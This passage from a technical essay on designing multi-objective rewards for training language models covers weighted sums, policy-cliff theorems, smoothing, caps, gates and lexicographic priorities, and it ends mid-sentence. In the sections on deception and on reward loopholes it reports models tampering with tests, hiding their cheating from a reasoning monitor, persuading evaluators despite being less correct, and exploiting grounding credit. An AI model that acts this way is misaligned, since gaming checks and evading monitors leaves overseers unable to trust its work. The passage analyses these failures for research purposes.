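The shape of the front determines the size of the jump. If the middle policy had a brevity of 0.50, it would be best for w between about 0.71 and 0.77, and the best policy would change in two smaller jumps. If the achievable policies filled a quarter circle, with accuracy² + brevity² = 1 along its edge, there would be no jump, and moving w from 0.74 to 0.76 would raise the best policy's accuracy only from 0.943 to 0.954.

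### How well the weights steer

Raising the weight on accuracy never lowers the accuracy of the best policy. Suppose policy P, with accuracy A and brevity B, is best at weight w, and P′, with A′ and B′, is best at a higher weight w′. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

wA + (1 − w)B ≥ wA′ + (1 − w)B′

w′A′ + (1 − w′)B′ ≥ w′A + (1 − w′)B

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives A′ − B′ ≥ A − B. If A′ were lower than A, B′ would be lower than B too, so P would dominate P′ and P′ could not be best at w′. The best policy's accuracy can therefore only stay the same or rise. It may stay the same over a wide range of weights, as it does in the example from 0 to 0.75.

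Training may not show even this pattern. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three sets of fixed weights. Each signal was 0 or 1 for a given answer. The results with GRPO, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run, were:

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
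|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy produced a model that scored slightly better on all three measures. The same happened with RLOO, one of the two other algorithms tested. This could not happen on the training problems if each policy were exactly optimal for its reward. But these results come from test problems, the optimisation was unfinished, and a gap of 0.005 in accuracy could easily be chance. Changing the weights within this range had little effect on accuracy.

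### Whether the missing policies matter

A policy that randomises, answering carefully 45% of the time and tersely 55% of the time, averages 0.845 on accuracy and 0.465 on brevity, which beats the middle policy on both. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that, with a finite number of states and actions, the average scores of all randomised policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that the Pareto front and the hull then coincide. The weights can miss good policies only if policies must be deterministic or are restricted in some other way.

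A common objection to fixed weights is weaker for language models because they normally sample their answers. Lu and colleagues write that fixed weights provably fail on fronts with dents, and that the problem is especially serious for language models because the mapping from a network's parameters to its scores is irregular. An irregular mapping can certainly keep a learning algorithm from finding the best policy. But if the network can represent mixtures of policies, the front of average scores has no dents, so the difficulty is in the search and not in how the sum ranks policies. A small network might be unable to represent some mixtures, and then the objection stands.

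Even with mixtures, the weights give poor control. At w = 0.75 every mixture of careful and terse scores exactly 0.75, and at any other weight one of the pure policies scores highest, so a designer who wants an average accuracy of 0.845 cannot get it by setting w. Averages also don't show what each user receives. If the middle policy writes every answer at medium length, replacing it with a mixture gives 45% of users long answers and the rest short ones.

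Tchebycheff scoring, a nonlinear alternative, starts from an ideal point that combines the best available value of each signal, here 0.90 for accuracy and 0.60 for brevity. It multiplies each policy's shortfalls from that point by the signal weights and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.09 for careful, 0.07 for terse and 0.048 for middle, so the method picks middle. If policies can be mixed, a mix of about 44% careful and 56% terse scores better still, and these shares change smoothly with the weights.

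*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, found that a smoothed version of this rule worked most reliably on strongly dented fronts. But the ideal point is usually unknown in advance, so the benchmark estimates it from the results so far, and the ranking of policies can change as the estimate moves.

Nonlinear rules are also harder to use with reinforcement learning, which commonly computes an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. A nonlinear function of total scores doesn't split up this way. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which the agent should finish as fast as possible while keeping a first objective above a pass mark. No weights can select the desired policy, because it is off the hull. Applying the pass mark to the average values of single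 actions also fails, because it leads to a policy that the desired one dominates. This difficulty helps explain why linear sums remain, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by far the most popular choice.

### The policy cliff, step by step

The switch between careful and terse is a simple case of a general result. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy depends on the reward. Its four-step argument uses the optimal value Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

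1. **Optimal values change gradually.** If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). A change of δ at every step adds up to at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, changing rewards by 0.001 can move a value by up to 0.1.
2. **The set of best actions can shrink at once.** An action that trails the leader by more than 2δ/(1 − γ) cannot catch up, because the leader's value falls by at most δ/(1 − γ) and the other's rises by at most the same amount. But if several actions tie for best, any of them can drop out after an arbitrarily small change.
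3. **Where one action is clearly best, the policy is stable.** If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, the best policy depends continuously on the reward. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so here continuity means that the best policy doesn't change at all until the reward reaches a tie.
4. **At a tie, the policy jumps.** Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best and the policy picks a₁. Raise the optimal value of a₂ by a small amount ε, leave the other tied actions alone, and work backwards to the rewards that would produce these values. They differ from the original rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε. Now a₂ is the only best action, so the policy must pick it, however small ε is.

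No tie-breaking rule avoids the fourth step, because the argument works whichever tied action the policy picks. Even if the policy chooses uniformly at random among m tied actions, the small change moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

Xu describes the first step as a standard result and derives the second from a known theorem about maximisation. The paper's contribution is to connect them and apply them to language models.

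The discounted formula suits a reward given at every step better than a score for a finished answer. GRPO doesn't discount within an answer, so γ = 1 and 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. But if the reward comes only once, at the end, changing it by at most δ changes the value of any choice by at most δ. Even then, a small change in the reward can suddenly switch the best policy when two choices are tied.

### How common the jumps are, and what they cost

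In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe the best policy as changing continuously over most of the range of rewards, with sparse discontinuities. In their example, an agent on a grid earns c times its horizontal position. It should go right for every positive c and left for every negative c, so the best policy switches only at c = 0, where all policies tie. They say that cases where jumps are not sparse can be constructed, but that they do not see this in practice.

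Xu argues that ties are widespread in language tasks when the reward checks only whether the answer is correct, because many wordings and lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer and all get the same score. A small change of weights would break a coincidental tie between two weighted sums, but these ties last as long as the reward checks only correctness.

Behaviour averaged over many prompts can still change gradually. Suppose each prompt's best answer switches at a different weight, and these weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Raising w from 0.74 to 0.76 then changes the best answer for only 4% of prompts. The average changes suddenly only if many prompts switch at nearly the same weight, for example because the same trade-off between length and accuracy applies to all of them.

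Near a jump in behaviour, the old and new policies also earn almost the same reward. At w = 0.76 the careful policy scores 0.756 and the terse one 0.752, so a model that stayed with the terse policy would lose only 0.004. If the rewards used in training are within δ of the true ones everywhere, the policy that is best for the training rewards has a true return at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. The stable values in Xu's first step therefore limit how much reward is lost.

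Xu replies that a language model's behaviour matters in itself. In Go, two equally good winning moves serve the player equally well, but two answers with the same reward may differ in honesty, tone or safety, and the user reads the answer. This is a fair point, but it makes the harm depend on what the reward leaves out. If only accuracy and brevity mattered, and the weights were right, nobody would have reason to mind a switch at a tie.

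The limit on lost return also requires the training reward to be accurate everywhere. A reward model can fit its training examples closely and still be far off on answers unlike them, and a policy trained to maximise its score may produce those answers. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarises work on which training data would guarantee low regret, meaning a small loss compared with the best possible policy. If the size of the reward model's errors is unknown, stability of values alone does not guarantee low regret.

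### Several reward models with fixed weights

Xu extends the argument to a model trained on several classes of prompts, such as mathematics, coding and safety, each with its own reward Rₖ. The policy doesn't receive a label for the class, so it has to infer the class from the text. Xu models this with an effective reward:

R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s)R₁(s, a) + … + w_N(s)R_N(s, a).

The weights vary continuously with the state s, lie between 0 and 1, and add up to 1. If no reward Rₖ changes by more than δ, neither does the effective reward, because a weighted average of changes is never larger than the largest of them. Optimal values again change by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the best policy can again switch suddenly at ties. Xu proves that the policy can switch by adding the same small change to every Rₖ, which adds exactly that change to the average.

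The proof assumes that the weighting functions stay fixed when the rewards change. If the weights depended on the rewards, a small change in one reward could also change the weights, and the limit on how much the effective reward can change would no longer hold. If the weights depended on the policy, the reward for an action would change as the policy learned, but the standard equations require it to stay fixed. The theorem therefore does not cover methods that adjust weights during training.

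The effective reward, R_eff, can also differ from the actual training objective. Training scores each episode with the reward for its own class and averages the results over episodes. Xu notes that the two agree if all classes share the same distribution of prompts and each weight equals the share of episodes from that class. Otherwise, R_eff is a hypothesis about how the model combines its tasks.

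A hand-weighted sum does not have this gap. The coding assistant's three signals all score the same answer, and their weights are constants that add up to 1, so the effective reward is the reward the designer wrote down. The theorem therefore fits this simple case better than the mixed training of large language models that motivated it.

### Smoothing the switch

Designers can remove the jump by paying the policy to stay random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) in state s. If the training objective adds α times this quantity at every step, the best policy is unique and takes the form of a softmax:

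π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α).

Here Q includes the value of future entropy, and α is the temperature. Xu proves that when no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any action or set of actions changes by at most

δ / (2α(1 − γ)).

The proof combines two bounds. Values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), as before. When values change by at most d, the softmax probabilities change by at most d/(2α).

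In a one-step example, the careful and terse policies are the only two actions. Their scores differ by 0.4w − 0.3, so the careful policy has probability 1/(1 + exp(−(0.4w − 0.3)/α)).

| Temperature α | Careful at w = 0.74 | Careful at w = 0.76 | Careful at w = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three rows are continuous in w, but at a temperature of 0.001 almost the whole switch still happens as w changes by 0.02. Between w = 0.74 and w = 0.76, the careful score rises by 0.012 and the terse one by 0.004. With a single decision γ is 0, so Xu's bound at temperature 0.01 is 0.012/0.02 = 0.6, compared with an actual shift of 0.20. At temperature 0.001 the bound is 6, which gives no information because a probability cannot change by more than 1. If γ were also 0.99, the reward would have to change by less than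 0.00002 for the bound to fall below 1.

Higher temperatures make the switch more gradual, but the policy then chooses the higher-scoring behaviour less consistently. At w = 0.90 the careful policy scores 0.06 higher, but at temperature 0.1 the assistant would still answer tersely 35% of the time. Xu warns that a random policy may also assign noticeable probability to subtly flawed or invented content if the reward barely penalises it.

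Language-model training more often uses a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's. Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker that favours, among the best policies, the one closest to the base model. The paper states its numerical bound only for the entropy bonus, but the KL penalty gives a solution of similar form for a single decision. Each action's probability is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(Q/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

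This moves the switch as well as smoothing it. Suppose the base model answers tersely 90% of the time. With β = 0.01, the careful policy needs a lead of 0.01 × ln 9, or about 0.022, to reach even odds, which happens at w ≈ 0.805 instead of 0.75. With β = 0.001, the crossing point is about 0.756. Two teams that use the same reward weights with different base models or penalties can therefore get different behaviour.

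### The perturbation experiments

Xu reports two controlled comparisons, both starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The model was trained on safety, human-values and general-task prompts, with a separate reward model for each class to score finished answers. Training used eight answers per prompt, advantages normalised within each group of eight, a learning rate of 0.000001 and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

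| Model | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | original set | original set |
| Model-2 | safety reward slightly modified | same as Model-1 |
| Model-3 | same as Model-1 | about 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

The prompts removed for Model-3 were ones that human annotators found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu tested the models on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data, and reported large differences in performance between Model-1 and each of the others. The comparison with Model-2 is more relevant here because only a reward changed, whereas removing prompts changes the training data even if every reward stays the same.

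These results support the warning that small edits to one reward model can affect behaviour widely, but they are much weaker evidence for a discontinuity. Xu calls the change to the safety reward slight but gives no measure of it, so readers can't compare the shift in behaviour with the bounds. The paper describes one model per condition and reports no repeated runs with identical rewards and data, which would show how much the benchmark scores vary by chance. Xu says training with a second software framework gave comparable results, which is some reassurance.

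The experiment also could not have shown a true jump in the optimal policy, because with a positive KL penalty that policy changes continuously with the reward, though it may change steeply. Even without the penalty, two points would not be enough to distinguish a jump from a steep change.

A more direct test would change one reward in many small steps, repeat each run several times, and use more than one KL coefficient. For a simple two-way choice, reducing the coefficient tenfold should make the transition about ten times narrower. Xu acknowledges in the paper's limitations that the theory lacks systematic quantitative experiments like these.

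### Deception, sophistry and sycophancy

Much of the paper applies the theory to failures reported by other researchers. Most of these examples have a simpler explanation, which Xu also proves and which doesn't require a jump. A policy that is best for an incomplete training reward can be worse than another policy under the complete reward. This happens when, in some state the policy reaches, another action is equally good for the training reward but would do better on the missing part.

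For example, OpenAI's o3-mini models trained on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. Tampering with the tests earned a high score, so the models learned to do it, and cheating attempts rose to nearly 80%. A grader that penalised tampering prevented this.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to showing a policy switch. Researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in the agent's written reasoning. The agent passed more tests honestly than before, but when it still cheated, its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu reads this as an abrupt move from open to hidden deception, but grants that the size of the reward change is unknown. The theorem concerns arbitrarily small changes in reward, while a new penalty aimed at the agent's main strategy may be a large change, which can produce a large change in behaviour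 without any discontinuity.

Xu makes a similar argument about training on human feedback. In one study, human evaluators rated the model 9.4 points higher after training, while its true correctness fell by 1.8 points. The model had become better at persuading people, so the evaluators' approval was a poor measure of correctness. These figures do not show how suddenly the policy changed as the reward changed.

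The introduction also lists sycophancy as a sign of brittleness, citing OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The reward signal added in that update could have caused a policy switch. But OpenAI didn't publish a series of models trained with different weights on that signal, so we can't tell from its account whether the change was sudden.

The theory is more convincing about deliberate tie-breaking. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small extra reward can make one of several tied actions strictly best, and cites a method that controls the length of a model's reasoning. The method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token the reasoning is over or under a target length. Among correct answers, the one with reasoning closest to the target length gets the highest reward.

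However, the penalty does more than break ties. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so avoiding that miss raises the expected reward even if it makes a correct answer nearly 30 percentage points less likely. A tie-breaker has to be smaller than any difference in the main signal that the designer cares about.

### The assumption that rewards are continuous

Xu's proofs assume that the reward is a continuous function of the state and the action. For a language model, every reward function is formally continuous, even a pass-or-fail reward that jumps from 0 to 1, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. Continuity only restricts how a function behaves as its inputs approach each other, and different texts in a finite set cannot get arbitrarily close.

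The discontinuity in Xu's theorem comes from choosing the best item on a list, not from steps in the reward. The best item can change suddenly even when every score changes smoothly. A pass-or-fail reward matters instead because it creates large groups of tied answers.

For a robot whose speeds and joint angles vary continuously, the assumption matters because it ensures that a best action exists, provided that the range of actions is bounded and includes its end points. Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its speed below 1 metre per second, and nothing at 1 or above. Any speed below 1 earns less than a speed slightly closer to 1, but at 1 the reward drops to 0, so no speed is best. Xu's argument starts from the set of best actions, which is empty here.

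## Caps, cut-offs and gates on the score of a finished answer

A plain weighted sum pays the same for every extra unit of a signal. Designers often want something else, such as a reward for clarity that stops growing once an answer is clear enough, or no credit for style when the program doesn't work. They get this by transforming a signal before adding it, or by making the credit for one signal depend on another. The table lists the common rules for an answer that receives a single score at its end. (Clamping every step of a longer episode has further effects, because the clamped values then add up.)

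| Rule | Formula | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | min(x, c) | Stop rewarding a signal once there is enough of it |
| Floor | max(x, c) | Limit how much one bad signal can subtract |
| Threshold | 1 if x ≥ c, otherwise 0 | State a requirement that an answer either meets or fails |
| Gate | y if x ≥ c, otherwise 0 | Pay for y only when x meets a condition |
| Smooth saturation | 1 − exp(−x/k) | Make each further gain worth less, without a sudden stop |

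A gate can also open gradually, for example by paying x × y.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) sets a floor of 0 on the reward. In its calculus example, the correct answer, 117, earns 1 and a known near miss, 118, earns 0.6. Any other answer earns a score for its steps. Models can collect that score by repeating early steps, so an answer that loops without reaching 117 loses 0.3. Because of the floor, looping answers whose steps earned 0.1 and 0.3 both end up at 0.

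Every rule in the table computes one number from the answer's own reward profile, so the ranking stays transitive by the earlier proof. But the rules can change which answer ranks higher and can create ties.

### How a cap reverses an order

Suppose the coding assistant's reward is 0.6 × tests + 0.4 × clarity. A polished answer scores 0.6 on tests and 0.9 on clarity, and a working answer scores 0.8 and 0.5. The polished answer wins, 0.72 to 0.68. If the designer caps the clarity score at 0.5, the polished answer drops to 0.56, while the working answer stays at 0.68 and now wins.

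The ranking reverses at a cap of 0.8, where both answers score 0.68. The polished answer scores higher if the cap is above 0.8, and the working answer scores higher if it is below. Each cap gives a consistent ranking, so the reversal can only appear when someone compares two versions of the reward or changes the cap during training.

The cap also gives the working answer the same reward as a third answer that scores 0.8 on tests and 0.9 on clarity, even though the third answer dominates it. This tie is right if clarity above 0.5 has no value. Smooth saturation avoids the tie. With k = 0.25, the reward is 0.75 for the polished answer, 0.83 for the working one and 0.87 for the third.

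### Groups of tied answers

If all the answers in a GRPO group get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group about how they differ, even if some are much better than others.

Pass-or-fail rewards produce many such groups when prompts are very easy or very hard for the model. A group of eight independent answers is all right or all wrong 0.8% of the time if the model's success rate on the prompt is 50%, 43% of the time if it is 10% or 90%, and 92% of the time if it is 1% or 99%. As training makes easy prompts easier, more of their groups tie.

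*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few GPUs, describes two runs in which many steps earned zero reward. An early run earned 0 for 156 steps because the base model never solved the task, so there was no success to reinforce. In a later run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics showed zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps. The team decided to stop it, but it turned out to be learning steadily from the other 30%. Verma recommends logging the share of tied groups and counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because all-right groups call for harder prompts and all-wrong groups for easier ones.

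Giving different kinds of answer the same score can encourage behaviour the designer may not want. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trains models to answer factual questions, and its correctness reward penalises incorrect, refused and empty answers equally. A model that doesn't know the answer can avoid the penalty only by guessing correctly, so this term on its own encourages guessing. The full reward also checks that the answer isn't empty and scores individual sentences against a body of text, so it can give different scores to answers that the correctness term scores equally.

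Another way to break ties is to add a signal that counts only for correct answers. *CRoS* (2026) gives a bonus to correct answers whose final result depends more strongly on the reasoning the model wrote. This separates answers in a group where all are correct, but doesn't help when all are wrong, which is the usual problem on hard prompts. The bonus also depends on an answer's rank among the correct answers in its group, so the same answer can receive different amounts in different groups.

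In GRPO, smooth saturation can give the model full-sized updates for negligible gains in clarity. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.953, 0.952, 0.951 and 0.950 because clarity has almost saturated and nothing else varies. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages, from +1.34 to −1.34, as answers A to D in the first section, whose rewards were a hundred times further apart. A hard cap would have set all four advantages to zero.

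### Steps, and noise at a pass mark

A threshold makes the reward jump, but it doesn't make the training objective jump. For a policy that samples its answers, the expected reward is

J = Σ (probability of answer y) × (reward of answer y).

A small change in the network's parameters slightly changes the probability of each answer but not its reward. If passing earns a bonus of 1, raising the probability of passing from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the expected reward by 0.01. The algorithm can follow this slope, but it has to estimate the slope from a few answers that each earned either the full bonus or none of it.

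Measurement error makes a pass mark less reliable at ranking answers close to it. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80 and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. An answer with a true quality of 0.79 passes about 42% of the time, and one with a true quality of 0.81 about 58% of the time. If the grader scores each answer once, only the better one passes in 34% of cases, and both get the same result in 49%. In 18% of cases only the worse one passes, and the update pushes the model the wrong way on this pair.

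The raw scores are noisy, so they would be unreliable here too. Telling the two answers apart with a given confidence takes about 55% more gradings with the pass mark than with the raw scores. The increase is much larger away from the mark. For true qualities of 0.90 and 0.92, using the pass mark takes about 11 times as many gradings, because both answers nearly always pass. This does not matter to a designer who has no interest in differences between answers above 0.80.

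Averaging four independent gradings halves the error, and the two answers near the mark then pass 34% and 66% of the time. Replacing the step with a ramp that rises from 0 at a quality of 0.70 to 1 at 0.90 also helps, because a small error then changes the reward slightly instead of switching it between 0 and 1.

### Paying for each signal separately

When the score is a weighted sum, an answer can earn credit for one signal while failing completely on another. The coding assistant's original weights were 0.6 for tests passed, 0.2 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity. With these weights, an empty program that passes no tests but gets full marks for clarity and brevity earns 0.40. An honest attempt that passes 40% of the tests and gets 0.4 for clarity and 0.3 for brevity earns 0.38.

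Verma's search agent learned to exploit a loophole of this kind in its reward. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward started from F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. The reward added credit for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed tool calls. Each term counted whether or not the answer was correct.

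At step 500 the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of test questions, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when answers grew until they hit the length limit. Doubling the limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked well grounded. The log shows only about one search per question at step 1,000, so the points for grounding and for economy seem a better explanation than extra searching. The results table omits the number of questions behind the two averages. The project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, and Verma calculates that with so few, a single score near 50% is uncertain by about 16 percentage points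 in either direction. The seven-point fall in exact matches is therefore less certain than the collapse that followed.

Small enough weights would limit the loophole, so Verma's argument that changing the weights would only move it is too strong. If the extra terms together could change the reward by at most 0.1, they could never make up for a loss of more than 0.1 in F1. But weights that small would do little to shape how the agent searches, which was the reason for adding the terms.

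### Paying only when the answer is correct

The replacement multiplies the extra terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties).

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−F1)), and each extra term keeps its own weight. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, so a completely wrong answer earns nothing for being well grounded. The gate rises to 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1.

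*StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images and text, uses a hard gate. A well-formatted answer earns 0.10 and a correct one earns 0.25. If the answer is correct, it also earns up to 0.75 for steps that match a reference solution, plus a small bonus for consistency. Ignoring that bonus, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a correct answer at least 0.25. Without the gate, a well-formatted wrong answer with perfectly matching steps would earn 0.85, more than the 0.725 for a well-formatted correct answer with half its steps matching.

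A gate protects only the signal it tests. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies its reward by a format check, which is 0 or 1, and by a factor for using the right language and script. The format check also rejects placeholders such as "none" where the reasoning should be. Correctness cannot make up for failing these conditions. But the reward they multiply gives task performance and a group of style measures a weight of 0.5 each. If both run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with a perfect style score ties with a correct answer whose style score is 0.

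Verma tested the search agent's reward by removing parts of it. Without the gate, the agent kept training but did worse, and its performance declined over time. With F1 as the only reward, it made many needless searches and collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600. These runs support using both the extra terms and the gate, but they don't show precisely how much the two help. Two later evaluations of the best gated checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma doesn't resolve the difference.

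The book recommends a smooth gate over a hard one partly because a smooth reward is differentiable. This is a weak reason, since policy-gradient methods don't use the reward's slope. A better reason, which Verma also gives, is that a smooth gate gives partly correct answers different scores, so fewer groups have tied scores. The book's later summary says "hard" gating worked for the search agent but puts the smooth formula next to it, so the results don't show which kind is better.

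Another weakness, which Verma doesn't discuss when presenting the formula, is that the gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that answers wrongly after 20 pointless searches earns 0, the same as one that answers wrongly after a single sensible search. If the penalty weights allow the weighted penalties to exceed the credit for grounding by more than 1.37, a perfectly correct answer can even earn less than a completely wrong one, since 1 − 0.73 × 1.37 is about 0.

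### What gating costs

A gate makes rewards sparser. If almost every answer is wrong, the gated terms are almost always off, and the model gets no guidance towards its first success. Verma warns that the search agent's gate worked only because F1 gave partial credit often enough to keep it open.

The difficulty is worse on long tasks such as filling in a web form. If each completed field earns points, an agent can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. If those points count only after a successful submission, an agent that has never submitted successfully learns nothing from the fields it filled in correctly. Verma proposes to divide the signals into three classes:

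- **Always active:** valid tool calls, safety rules and penalties for repeating the same action.
- **Active after verified progress:** for example, points for a field once a program has checked that it contains the right value.
- **Active after success or verified progress:** efficiency and the quality of the route taken.

This still applies penalties when the model fails, which the search agent's gate did not do. It also gives a model that does not yet succeed something to learn from, but each kind of progress needs a reliable check. Verma suggests leaving the last gate partly open early in training and making it strict once the model sometimes succeeds. Supervised training on examples or easier tasks can help the model reach those first successes.

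### Strict priorities

A designer may want to go further and give tests absolute priority over clarity. Under this rule, called a lexicographic order, clarity counts only when the test scores are exactly equal.

A weighted sum can easily express a lexicographic order when the first signal has only a few possible values. With 20 tests, the share passed changes in steps of 0.05, so tests + 0.04 × clarity gives the lexicographic order exactly, because moving clarity from 0 to 1 changes the score by less than passing one more test. More tests require a smaller weight, and if the first signal is continuous, no weight is small enough.

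Debreu showed that no other real-valued function can represent the order either. Suppose a function u did, with both signals taking every value from 0 to 1.

1. For each test score t, the answer (t, 1) beats (t, 0), so u(t, 1) > u(t, 0). The two values have a gap between them, and every such gap contains a fraction.
2. If t′ is higher than t, then (t′, 0) beats (t, 1). The gap for t′ therefore lies entirely above the gap for t.
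3. So each test score has a different fraction in its gap. But the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers from 0 to 1 cannot, so there aren't enough fractions. No such u exists.

In practice, the main drawback of a lexicographic order is that a trivial difference can decide the comparison. If tests rank above clarity, a program that passes an extra 0.1% of the tests beats one that is far clearer.

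Thresholds remove this drawback. In Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the designer puts the objectives in order of importance and gives each one except the last a level that is good enough. The comparison caps each value at that level before applying the lexicographic order. With a level of 0.9 for tests, an answer with 0.91 on tests and 0.8 on clarity beats one with 0.95 and 0.4, because both count as 0.9 on tests. An answer with 0.89 on tests loses to both, however clear it is. This ranking is transitive too, because it is a lexicographic order on the capped values. (A rule that treats any two test scores within 0.05 of each other as equal is different, and can create circles.)

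### Why the usual learning equation fails

Applying a thresholded order to one finished answer requires only the comparison. Problems arise when the objectives are totals over many actions. Q-learning, a standard method for such tasks, estimates action values Q(s, a) with the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method from 1998, learns min(threshold, Q) for each objective. In every state it keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second, and so on. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) shows that the capped values do not obey the equation the method uses. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the discount factor is 0.95, and an action earns nothing now but leads to a state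 worth 1.0. The action is worth 0.95, which meets the threshold. But the method has stored the next state's value as 0.9, so it computes 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the action appears to fall short.

Errors in a neural network's estimates add to this. Li and Czarnecki consider a safety objective that gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In a safe state, an underestimate larger than (1 − 1/γ) × threshold wrongly lowers the learned value. With a threshold of −0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that limit is only about 0.001.

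Even if the agent learns uncapped values, an ordinary Q value does not account for the points already earned. Suppose an agent must collect at least 10 points on the first objective during an episode. If it reaches some state with 8 points, it still needs 2, but if it reaches the same state with 10, it can turn to the second objective. The right action therefore depends on the running total. Including that total in the state solves the problem but makes the number of states much larger.

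Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal, which gives a reward R, and its second is to avoid a bad tile. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the bad tile, while a four-step detour avoids it. If the threshold equals R, discounting puts the value of every action except the final one below the threshold. The agent then maximises the first objective alone and walks over the bad tile. Without discounting, every action that can still lead to the goal is worth R, including standing still next to it, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal.

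Li and Czarnecki's own method learns uncapped values and accepts any action whose value is within a fixed slack of the best action's value. Tercan and Prabhu show that this fails in the same maze. With a discount factor of 0.95, the slack must be at least 0.093R to permit the detour and less than 0.05R to make the agent take the last step to the goal. Both conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1.

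### Projecting the updates

Tercan and Prabhu adjust the policy directly, without using Q values. For each objective, their algorithm computes the direction of parameter change that would improve it fastest. It then works on the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If that objective's direction would harm a more important one, the algorithm turns it towards the more important objective's direction before taking the step.

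An angle Δ sets how far it turns. With Δ = 0, the new direction may be at right angles to that of the more important objective. This protects that objective only for infinitely small steps, because on a curved surface a real step can still lower it. A larger Δ keeps a safety margin. The paper proves that sufficiently small steps never lower the more important objectives, but the proof assumes smooth, concave functions, which neural-network policies don't generally have.

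On a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs succeeded in at least 90% of test episodes, compared with 4 of 10 on a maze where reaching the goal came first. On a third task, finding one fruit in a tree by its six nutrients, both thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 failed, and the result depended heavily on Δ. The method therefore solves problems that thresholded Q-learning can't, but not reliably. Tercan and Prabhu suggest combining it with a more stable learning algorithm than the simple one they used.

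### Constraints in place of weights

Constrained optimisation, which maximises one signal subject to minimum levels for the others, is the more common way to set a required level. If a policy can meet all the thresholds at once, their order of importance makes no difference, and a thresholded lexicographic problem becomes a constrained one. If no policy can, Tercan and Prabhu note that the designer can start with the most important constraint and add the others in order until no policy satisfies them all. With K objectives, this takes up to about K optimisations.

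A constraint lets the designer specify a level in the signal's own units and leave the exchange rate to the algorithm. Take the careful and terse policies from the discussion of weighted sums, where no weight selected an average accuracy of 0.845. A designer can instead ask for the greatest brevity with an accuracy of at least 0.845, and the best policy is then the mixture of 45% careful and 55% terse answers. A standard algorithm maximises

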